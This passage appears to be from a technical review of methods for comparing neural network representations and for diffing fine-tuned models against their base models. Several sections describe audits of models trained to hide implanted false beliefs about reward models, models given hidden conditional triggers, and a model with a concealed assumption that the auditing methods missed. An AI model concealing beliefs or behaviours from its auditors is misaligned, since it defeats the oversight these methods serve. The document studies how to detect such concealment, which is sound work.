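The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. In *TLDChoiceNet*, Ning and Braza (2026) trained a small convolutional network on one set of images and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 photographs of plant leaves. When the first set showed plant diseases, the weights changed less during fine-tuning than when it showed unrelated subjects, and CKA between the networks before and after fine-tuning was higher. This is weak evidence that the measures agree in general, because Ning and Braza present the comparison only as charts for one small network and wrongly describe CKA as invariant to linear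 transformation.

### When cosine similarity falls but CKA stays high

Cosine similarity can also compare a single input's activations before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning rotates every activation vector in a two-neuron layer by 60 degrees in the same direction, the cosine similarity between each input's old and new activations is 0.5, but CKA is still 1.

A low cosine with a high CKA may mean that the representation rotated, or that one very strong direction kept CKA near 1 while the activations for many inputs changed in other directions. To tell these apart, researchers can find the rotation that best aligns the two models' activations on half the inputs and apply it to the other half. If the cosines there return to nearly 1, the representation rotated, but if they stay low, it was rearranged in a way that CKA didn't detect.

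Even a pure rotation affects the outputs unless later layers compensate. In the two-neuron example, an output that depends only on neuron 1 receives different values after the rotation. Researchers can check for compensation by passing the rotated activations through the base model's later layers. If the outputs get worse with those layers but not with the fine-tuned model's later layers, the fine-tuned layers have adapted to the rotation.

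*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used both measures to look for this case. It compared models fine-tuned on clean data with copies fine-tuned on corrupted data, rather than base models with fine-tuned ones. The models were GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, and the tasks were judging reviews, answering questions and translating English into French. In the corrupted data, 20% to 40% of the examples had wrong labels, typos or grammatical errors.

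Cosine similarity and CKA gave consistent patterns across layers, so a simple rotation doesn't explain the results. Wrong labels generally caused the largest changes. CKA fell to between 0.11 and 0.42 under noise, compared with at least 0.890 between clean models trained with different seeds. But that baseline may understate how much results vary between seeds when training is noisy. With 40% of labels wrong, Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% on reviews across three seeds.

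The representations also changed where the predictions didn't. For Qwen2 fine-tuned with 40% of the review labels wrong, last-layer CKA was 0.260 on the reviews whose predictions changed and 0.612 on the rest. Both values are well below the seed baseline, so a large change in an input's representation doesn't imply a different prediction.

### Does fine-tuning mainly change the late layers?

Many fine-tuning methods assume that the late layers change most, and so freeze the early layers or give them lower learning rates. Billa tested this assumption on nine models with 110 to 350 million parameters, including two that are not Transformers. Billa trained each model on several objectives under five common set-ups, for 190 runs in total, then recorded activations on 290 probe inputs at seven depths, averaged them over the tokens of each input, and measured the change with Procrustes distance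 and linear CKA.

In 189 of the 190 runs, a straight line fitted to the change at each depth sloped upwards, whichever measure Billa used. Six larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also had upward slopes when measured by Procrustes distance. The general tendency for later layers to change more therefore seems robust for these kinds of training, which did not include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

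The last layer doesn't necessarily change most, even when the slope is upward. SimCSE, one of the objectives, trains a model to give two slightly different encodings of the same sentence similar representations. In Pythia-160m, the Procrustes distance after this training was 1.18 at 40% of the depth and 0.57 at the last layer. CKA showed the same pattern.

How much of the change is concentrated in the last layer depends heavily on the measure. The next table gives the last layer's share of the total change over the seven depths, calculated from Billa's layer-by-layer results. Each model continued training on its original objective.

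| Model | Procrustes distance | Squared Procrustes distance | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27% | 42% | 44% |
| Pythia-160m | 28% | 48% | 59% |
| OPT-125m | 56% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-2 medium | 62% | 93% | 99% |

Much of the gap arises because the two measures scale differently. For small changes, 1 − CKA grows quadratically with the size of the change, while Procrustes distance grows linearly. Squaring the Procrustes distances brings the shares much closer together and almost removes the difference for BERT-base.

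The rest of the gap probably comes from CKA's insensitivity to weak directions. In one OPT-125m run, the Procrustes distance at 90% of the depth was 0.257, while 1 − CKA was only 0.001. Changes in weak directions could produce both values. If one unchanged direction held 96.7% of the variance and the remaining 3.3% were completely rearranged, the Procrustes distance would be 0.257 and 1 − CKA would be about 0.001 or less. Billa's conclusion that OPT and GPT-2 put 98% to 100% of their change into the last layer rests on CKA, so it may partly reflect CKA's insensitivity to changes in earlier layers.

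Billa also asked whether late layers change more only because they receive larger updates. A control called equal-step rescaled each layer's updates to 0.1% of the norm of that layer's weights. For models trained to predict the next token, the table shows the slope of the Procrustes distance from the start of the network to the end.

| Model | Ordinary training | Equal-step |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
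| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In OPT and GPT-2, each layer's attention step feeds its feed-forward step. In Pythia and CodeGen, the two steps run in parallel on the same input. Among the smaller models, Billa found that the parallel ones lost their slope more often, particularly with SimCSE and a related objective. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, the sequential ones lost it more often, so the design alone doesn't explain the results.

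The equal-step control equalises the size of each step but not the total distance the weights travel. Over 15,625 steps of 0.1%, steps in unrelated directions would add up to roughly 12.5% of the original norm, while steps in a consistent direction would add up to far more. Equal-step training also changed the representations much more than ordinary training did in many runs. In BERT-base trained with SimCSE, the distance at a quarter of the depth was 1.02 with equal steps and 0.18 with ordinary training. And because changes in earlier layers affect later ones, an upward slope could appear even if every layer contributed equally.

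In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, noise changed the attention patterns of GPT-2 and Qwen2 mostly in the early layers, but CKA usually fell most in the later ones. A statement about which layers changed therefore has to specify what changed in them.

### Why the layer that changes most need not cause the new behaviour

A change in activations affects a model's behaviour only if later layers use the direction in which it occurs. In the two-neuron example, suppose the next layer uses only neuron 2. Doubling neuron 1's weight then produces an average squared change of 100 in the activations but has no effect on the output. Doubling neuron 2's weight doubles the output, even though the average squared change in the activations is only 0.01.

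Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared where fine-tuning changes models with where the models perform the task. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on two data sets each for sentiment analysis, question answering and translation. The largest changes, as measured by CKA, were in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

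Li and colleagues used Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) to find the parts of the model that mattered for each task. EAP starts with pairs of inputs, such as a film review and the same review with its emotional words masked. For each connection between two components, it uses gradients to estimate how much the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer would change if the connection carried the masked version's activations. The researchers kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up the scores in each layer.

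The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak, but they support this with charts rather than a correlation coefficient. To check the gradient estimates, they replaced the activations on the selected connections. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. EAP found connections that matter more than most, but the large drop for random connections suggests that many others matter too.

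High importance in the fine-tuned model doesn't show that a component causes the new behaviour either, because the base model may already have used it in the same way. For example, an early layer that identifies the subject of a sentence could be essential to a translation but have changed very little during fine-tuning.

Billa tested whether the layers that change most are the best places to train. The runs put LoRA adapters either in the layers with the largest CKA changes or in randomly chosen layers, with the same number of trainable parameters. On Mamba, a language model that is not a Transformer, the layers with the largest changes did better on average for all three objectives. On BERT-base, the random layers did better for two of the three, including filling in hidden words, where they reached a lower loss (2.305 compared with 2.440). Spreading the adapters over all layers did at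 least as well as either choice in every case.

The training method can also determine which weights change. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) trained only a narrow slice of each selected weight matrix, moving it to a new position every 500 steps. Slices one row or column wide often matched full fine-tuning. They argue that this works because a pretrained model's activations already contain most of what a new task needs, so almost any slice can make use of it. Unfamiliar tasks need wider slices. Two fine-tuned models could therefore learn the same task through changes to different weights.

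A more direct test is to restore the base model's weights in one layer of the fine-tuned model and see whether the new behaviour disappears. Putting the fine-tuned layer into the base model tests whether that layer is enough to produce the behaviour. Neither swap is conclusive alone, because restoring one layer won't remove the behaviour if another layer can also produce it, and transplanting one layer won't produce the behaviour if it needs two. Restoring groups of layers together can distinguish these cases.

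## What do methods that describe individual differences find that a similarity score misses?

Methods that describe individual differences can reveal a topic, habit or type of refusal that fine-tuning added, even if the change is too rare or too uniform to lower a similarity score much. These methods compare the models' activations, the raw scores the models give to possible next tokens, or their written answers.

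### How CKA can stay near 1

CKA summarises all the probe inputs in one number, so a large change to a few of them has little effect on it. Suppose 1,000 inputs have activations of length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, and fine-tuning gives some of these inputs an extra component of length 1 in a new direction and changes nothing else. For each affected input, the change is as large as the original activation. Linear CKA between the old and new activations is about 0.99995 if one input changes, 0.995 if ten change and 0.75 if a hundred change.

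Centring removes any shift in the activations that is the same on every input, so CKA, CCA and centred Procrustes distance can't detect it. Such a shift can still change everything the model writes, unless later layers compensate for it.

### Reading the average change in activations

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that the average change can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data. They ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference:

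$$\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i)-\mathbf h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right).$$

They then translated this vector into words in two ways. One passes it through the model's output layer. The other, called Patchscope, inserts it into the model as the model continues a simple pattern of repeated words, and records the next token. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions, which made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

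The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The last had learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers, and its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

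To test whether the results were useful, the researchers asked a language-model agent to work out the aim of each fine-tuning. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. For the models with false facts, the agent only had to identify the general topic to get a 2.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
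| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper's main text reports no CKA scores for these models, so the contrast with CKA is an inference. If fine-tuning had only added the average difference to every activation at a given position, CKA at that position would be exactly 1, even though the difference would still be readable. The real models probably changed in other ways too, which would lower their scores by an unknown amount. The researchers suspect that one of them, Gemma 3 1B, changed substantially.

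The traces seem to come from overfitting. All the training documents for a model shared one subject, so the model could improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. The researchers tested this on three models by replacing the fine-tuned activations with the base model's along the direction of the average difference between the two. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models and better on unrelated text in two.

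Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much weaker, although in Llama 3.2 1B it also weakened the false beliefs. Ordinary chat training, which turns a base model into an assistant, left little or no readable trace, so the method suits narrow fine-tuning. Averaging also cancels any change that pushes different inputs in opposite directions.

### High CKA without the same features

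A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a layer in more detail. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each input. Each direction is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, used SAEs to follow features through the training of a 12-layer image model. They trained a separate SAE for each layer at each stage of training, then matched features that ranked the same images in a similar order. They then took one layer, as it was after the first pass through the data, and compared its features with its linear CKA scores against other layers and later stages.

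CKA followed the general trend, but individual features from the same layer developed very differently. Some stayed near one layer, some became easiest to detect in earlier layers, and others spread across the network. Järve and colleagues conclude that two layers can have high CKA while encoding different features, or low CKA while supporting related ones.

Their charts illustrate this conclusion but don't measure how often it applies. They trained the SAEs only once, so a feature might seem to disappear because one SAE failed to learn it. The example with 1,000 inputs supports the first half of the conclusion more directly, because CKA is still 0.995 even though ten inputs gain a feature that the original representation lacks.

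### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the need to match separate dictionaries by learning one for both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method, which works as follows for a base model and its chat version:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations of one layer for each token.
2. Pass both activation vectors into a shared encoder, which gives every feature $j$ a strength $f_j$. Most strengths are 0.
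3. Rebuild each model's activations from the same strengths but with separate decoder vectors, $\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf h}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}+\mathbf b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde{\mathbf h}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}+\mathbf b^{\text{chat}}.$$

4. Train the encoder and decoders to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, called an L1 penalty:

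$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

If only the chat model uses a feature, the base decoder has no need for it, and its vector should shrink to length 0. Researchers therefore label features by comparing the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

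A feature counts as shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is above 0.9, and base-only if it is below 0.1. A feature with lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model has a $\Delta_j$ of 0.975, so it counts as chat-only.

### Why many "chat-only" features were artefacts

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It identified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most were also present in the base model. The L1 penalty can cause this error in two ways.

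One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a weak base-model version of a feature. Suppose a concept has strength $a$ in a model's activations, and rebuilding it with strength $u$ gives a loss of $(a-u)^2+u$. The loss is lowest at $u=a-0.5$, or at 0 if $a$ is below 0.5. A concept with strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model is therefore rebuilt with strengths of 2.5 and 0, so it looks chat-only although both models contain it.

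The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate features. One shared feature with decoder lengths of 1 and 1 incurs a penalty of $f(1+1)$. A chat-only and a base-only feature that are active on the same inputs incur $f(1+0)+f(0+1)$, which is equal, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

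To detect these artefacts, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. This method, latent scaling, finds the multiplier

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\left\|\mathbf h^{\text{base}}(x)-\beta f_j(x)\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\right\|^2$$

and divides it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. Applying the calculation to the crosscoder's reconstruction error tests for shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction itself tests for decoupling. Many chat-only features had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, and some had error ratios of about 0.5.

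Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to 0. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of an active feature's decoder vector, so weak base versions can survive. It also discourages splitting a shared concept, because that uses two of the limited places instead of one. The new crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but more of them were truly specific to the chat model. Their error ratios were close to 0, and their reconstruction ratios no longer overlapped with those of shared features.

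The corrected features were also easier to interpret. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes one that responded strongly to a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not to the claim that it is in Paris. Others responded to personal questions or to different reasons for refusing a request. When the researchers amplified refusal features, the chat model refused to explain how to make cheese.

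Even a corrected crosscoder can miss differences, because training favours shared features, which help to rebuild two sets of activations but take up only one place each in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

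Dumas and colleagues therefore trained an SAE directly on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. To compare it with the crosscoder, they added each method's reconstruction of this difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the predictions from unmodified base activations and the chat model's own predictions. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60%, and so did the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct.

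### Using crosscoders on other comparisons

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used BatchTopK crosscoders to predict the side effects of making models unlearn hazardous knowledge. A language model described the changed features and assigned them to subjects such as chemistry, and the researchers checked whether test scores in those subjects had changed. They report that the predictions were 92% to 98% accurate for three models, compared with 47% for random guesses. The abstract gives a maximum of 95%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

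Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Anthropic describes a version whose dictionary has three fixed sections, one for shared features and one for the features specific to each model. This prevents training from forcing every concept into a shared feature. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B revealed a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it let the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements.

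They also found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the evidence that it controls Llama's normal behaviour is weaker. The Qwen feature reappeared in all five repetitions of the analysis, and the Llama feature in four. However, one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, few of which may matter for safety. The method also doesn't show whether developers created a feature deliberately.

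### Ranking tokens by the change in their scores

Researchers can avoid internal activations by comparing the models' logits, their raw next-token scores. For a token $v$ and a text $x$, *Diff Mining* calculates

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

With the recommended settings, both models process the first 30 tokens of 1,000 unrelated texts. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A token can rank high even if the fine-tuned model would almost never generate it in those texts.

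The method found more relevant tokens than the average activation difference did, and the agent described the fine-tuning more accurately with those tokens. This held for every data mix tested, up to two unrelated documents for each fine-tuning document.

A second version uses non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. On a model with false beliefs about both baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents.

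The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what reward models, which score answers during training, score highly. The researchers had then trained it to hide these beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

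But "chocolate" identifies only the topic, and an auditor without the list of beliefs would still have to work out what the model believes about it. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. The choice of text also affects the results. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text. The method requires both models to use the same set of tokens, and it would probably struggle with a behaviour with no characteristic vocabulary.

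### Comparing written answers

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods for describing differences between models from their answers alone. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more harmful advice". In the second, a separate model with an SAE processes all the answers, and the features whose frequency differs most between the two models' answers become hypotheses.

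Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each pair of answers, a language-model judge decided whether the hypothesised behaviour was present and, if so, which model showed it more. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and its accuracy is the share of those cases in which it was right about which model showed the behaviour more. Language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge accepted on the original 1,000 prompts.

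The language-model and SAE methods were similar in accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the language-model method gave more abstract descriptions and usually had a higher acceptance rate. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method described the newer version as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that tables had increased, from 0.7% of the older version's answers to 13.9% of the newer version's.

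Both methods also found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial tips gave harmful advice. This hypothesis had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). Only the language-model method found that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method found the main change in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its users were women. They found instead that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the fine-tuning. The model never stated its assumption in answers to the WildChat prompts, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it. The five measures don't count missed differences, so a method can score well on all of them and still miss the most important change.

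### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts may contain few or none that trigger a rare behaviour. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind describes agents that write their own prompts, compare the two models' answers and test suspected differences over up to ten rounds. Their instructions are to assume the models are identical until they have strong evidence of a difference.

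The agents rarely reported a difference between identical models. In other tests, the researchers gave one model a hidden conditional instruction, such as to reply in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. One agent reported that the model answered short English prompts in French and longer ones in English. Agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it.

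The researchers also tried subtler behaviours, such as answers about 10% longer than normal or different indentation in Python code. Agents that could compare two models almost always did better than agents that saw only one. Without a second model, an agent can't tell that two-space indentation is new. The agents also found differences between released models. In stories about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often called them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the sex and the name.

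The agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about its users, even though they could choose their own questions. They reported that it gave shorter answers, used less formatting and reminded users less often that it was an AI. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose side effects were more noticeable than the behaviour its developers intended. That is plausible, but an auditor who relied on the agents would still have missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internal activations might have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

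## How do researchers reconcile conflicting comparisons?

When two comparisons conflict, researchers can first check whether the scores differ only because each method prepares the data differently. They can then use theorems to check which combinations of scores are possible, compare each score with its own baselines, and test whether one network can use the other's activations. Averaging the scores rarely helps, because the average doesn't show what kind of change occurred.

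### Two methods that differ mainly in centring

Neuroscientists often compare representations with representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each network, they make a table of the distances between its representations of every pair of inputs, then measure how well the tables agree. Linear CKA compares tables of dot products instead. Williams (2024) shows in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* that the two approaches are largely equivalent once RSA also centres its tables.

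The reason is short. If $K$ is the Gram matrix, the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

Centring removes the first two terms, because each depends on only one input, and leaves $HDH=-2HKH$. The factor of −2 appears in both networks' tables, so it cancels in the cosine. RSA with squared distances, centring and cosine similarity is therefore exactly linear CKA.

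Without matching steps, the scores can be far apart. In the four-input example, inputs 1 and 2 have a squared distance of 4 in $X$ and 16 in $Y$. The same two tables of squared distances give four different scores:

| How the tables are compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine, no centring | 0.79 |
| Cosine after centring (linear CKA) | 0.47 |
| Pearson correlation over the six pairs of inputs | −0.04 |
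| Spearman rank correlation over the six pairs | 0.50 |

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives an example with three inputs where linear CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA is about 0.33, the lowest uncentred score possible for three points in a plane. Williams also shows that RBF CKA is equivalent to centred RSA with distances that level off as inputs move apart. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives a single formula for RSA and linear CKA in a model of networks that store more features than they have neurons.

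The result doesn't settle every conflict between RSA and CKA. Williams leaves out versions of RSA that use Spearman's rank correlation, which many studies prefer. Yamins and Nayebi cite Soni and colleagues (2024), who compared scores across a large collection of models and found a correlation of only 0.64 between RSA and CKA. Each agreed slightly better with ridge regression, a linear prediction method that penalises large coefficients (0.73 for RSA and 0.67 for CKA). Differences in centring could explain part of the disagreement. Yamins and Nayebi also suggest duplicated or rescaled neurons and uneven sampling of neurons in the brain data as causes. Researchers who have the activations can separate these explanations by recalculating both scores with the same centring and correlation.

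### Which combinations of scores are possible

Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes error and a good linear prediction. If the linear CKA is $c$, the squared distance between the two centred Gram matrices, each scaled to norm 1, is $2(1-c)$. A standard matrix inequality limits how far apart the activations themselves can be after the best rotation and rescaling. Since a rotation followed by a rescaling is a linear map, the best linear prediction must do at least as well.

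If the layer being predicted is at least as wide as the other, and $R^2$ is the share of its variance that the best linear prediction explains, their bound becomes

$$1-R^2\le\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-c)}{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the predicted layer's participation ratio, and $r$ is at most the total number of neurons in the two layers. For two layers of 768 neurons and a participation ratio of 50, the guarantee is as follows:

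| Linear CKA | Guaranteed $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | None |
| 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 0.75 |
| 0.9999 | 0.92 |

Scores that most researchers would call very high therefore guarantee little in wide layers. This guarantee is for the worst case, and Yamins and Nayebi derive a stronger one for layers without very weak directions. The first guarantee also applies to total variance, so a weak direction can disappear completely while $R^2$ stays near 1.

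The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have equal variance. One network has $M$ copies of the first neuron and one of the second, while the other network has one copy of the first and $M$ of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so both compute the same function, and each layer predicts the other perfectly. Linear CKA between them is

$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

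which is 0.47 for four copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

A high $R^2$ with a low CKA is therefore an ordinary result, and suggests that the layers hold the same information at different strengths. In the 768-neuron example, a linear CKA of 0.9999 with an $R^2$ of 0.3 would be impossible if both scores used the same inputs. A researcher who found this combination should look for a mistake, such as activations saved in a different order or a ridge penalty that is too strong.

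These guarantees apply only to linear CKA. Even a perfect RBF CKA score doesn't guarantee that a linear map relates the original activations. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) also derives bounds on CCA and CKA from how closely two representations can be aligned, but it defines alignment differently for each measure, so such bounds are hard to combine into one rule.

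Yamins and Nayebi predict that ridge regression should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA among networks that have all learned a difficult task well, because ridge regression ignores duplication and rescaling. They acknowledge that Bo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite, but attribute this to the randomised networks in that comparison, which their theory doesn't cover. They haven't tested their prediction.

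### Comparing each score with its own baselines

A CKA of 0.6 and a neighbour overlap of 0.25 can be equally far above chance. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap lists each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks and averages the share that the lists have in common. For $n$ inputs with neighbour lists $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, it is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)\big|.$$

If an input's two lists of ten share five neighbours, it contributes 0.5, whereas Jaccard similarity would give it 0.33.

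Shuffling the inputs of one network removes any real correspondence, and the average overlap is then $k/(n-1)$. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01 for any two networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average for ordinary linear CKA under the same shuffling as $\sqrt{\gamma_A\gamma_B}/(n-1)$, where $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ are the layers' participation ratios, so this average varies between pairs of layers.

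*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns this null baseline into a correction that works for any measure. Researchers shuffle one network's inputs many times (200 in the paper's experiments), recalculate the score each time, and find the threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right).$$

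For example, using invented numbers, calibration turns a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 into 0.20, and an overlap of 0.25 with a threshold of 0.02 into 0.23. Both scores now have a meaningful zero, but they still measure different things, so the paper compares how each measure changes as models improve instead of comparing their values directly.

Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Tokens from the same document are not, so researchers would have to restrict the shuffling to preserve such groups.

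Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs of layers, so one pair may score high by chance. To correct for this, researchers apply the same shuffle to all the layers, take the highest score again, and use the highest scores from repeated shuffles to set the threshold.

A fine-tuned model will nearly always resemble its base model far more than chance would produce, so exceeding a null baseline shows little. A seed baseline is more informative in this case because it shows how much networks differ when only the random initialisation or data order changes. However, a seed baseline from one training procedure may be misleading for another. *From Plato to Aristotle* trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none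 of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, however many training examples they had. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, pairs reliably reached 0.99 from 4,096 examples upwards.

### Can one network use the other's activations?

Model stitching tests this directly. Researchers connect the early layers of one network, the front model, to the later layers of another, the end model. They freeze both and train only a small linear map between them. If the combined network performs well, the end model can use the front model's representation. In the four-input example, stitching would succeed perfectly despite the linear CKA of 0.47, because a linear map turns $X$ into $Y$.

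*What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) reports a conflict between the two methods in particle physics. It compares ParT and Lund-ParT, which classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. On 5,000 jets, linear CKA between the networks rose from 0.76 to 0.93 with depth. But when ParT's later layers received Lund-ParT's activations, the retained AUC stayed between 0.991 and 0.992. AUC measures how well the combined network separates types of jet, and a value this high leaves little room for improvement. However, a stricter measure, the rejection of background jets, also improved only slightly and remained less than half of ParT's own. The rise in CKA didn't mean that ParT could extract more from Lund-ParT's activations.

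Successful stitching can also be misleading, because it doesn't show that two networks use the same cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) discusses a 2025 study in which Smith and colleagues stitched together networks trained to solve the same task using different visual cues. The combined networks still worked. For example, if one network recognises a category by its shape and another by a coloured mark, both may produce an activation that means "this category", and the map only has to translate one into the other.

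The result also depends on how researchers train the map. They can train it to produce the correct labels, the end model's outputs, or the end model's activations at the join. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider the first two methods too forgiving, because the map may get the right output by exploiting quirks in the end model. Matching activations can be too strict, since it also penalises differences that don't affect what the later layers compute.

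Their remedy is to adjust random noise until the front model represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image, then train the map on these artificial inputs to match the end model's responses to them. If the end model relies on the same cues as the front model, it responds to the artificial input as it does to the original image, and the map also works on real images. If it relies on other cues, it responds differently and the map learns the wrong translation. Training on correct labels wouldn't expose this, because the labels don't depend on how the end model responds.

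Athanasiadis and colleagues report that the method separates networks that use different cues. With it, they also found ordinary networks to be less similar than earlier studies suggested to networks trained to resist adversarial images, which attackers alter slightly to cause mistakes. All their experiments used ResNet-18 image classifiers and small images in ten categories. They acknowledge that no objective measure of meaningful similarity exists, so they judged the method by whether its results matched reasonable expectations.

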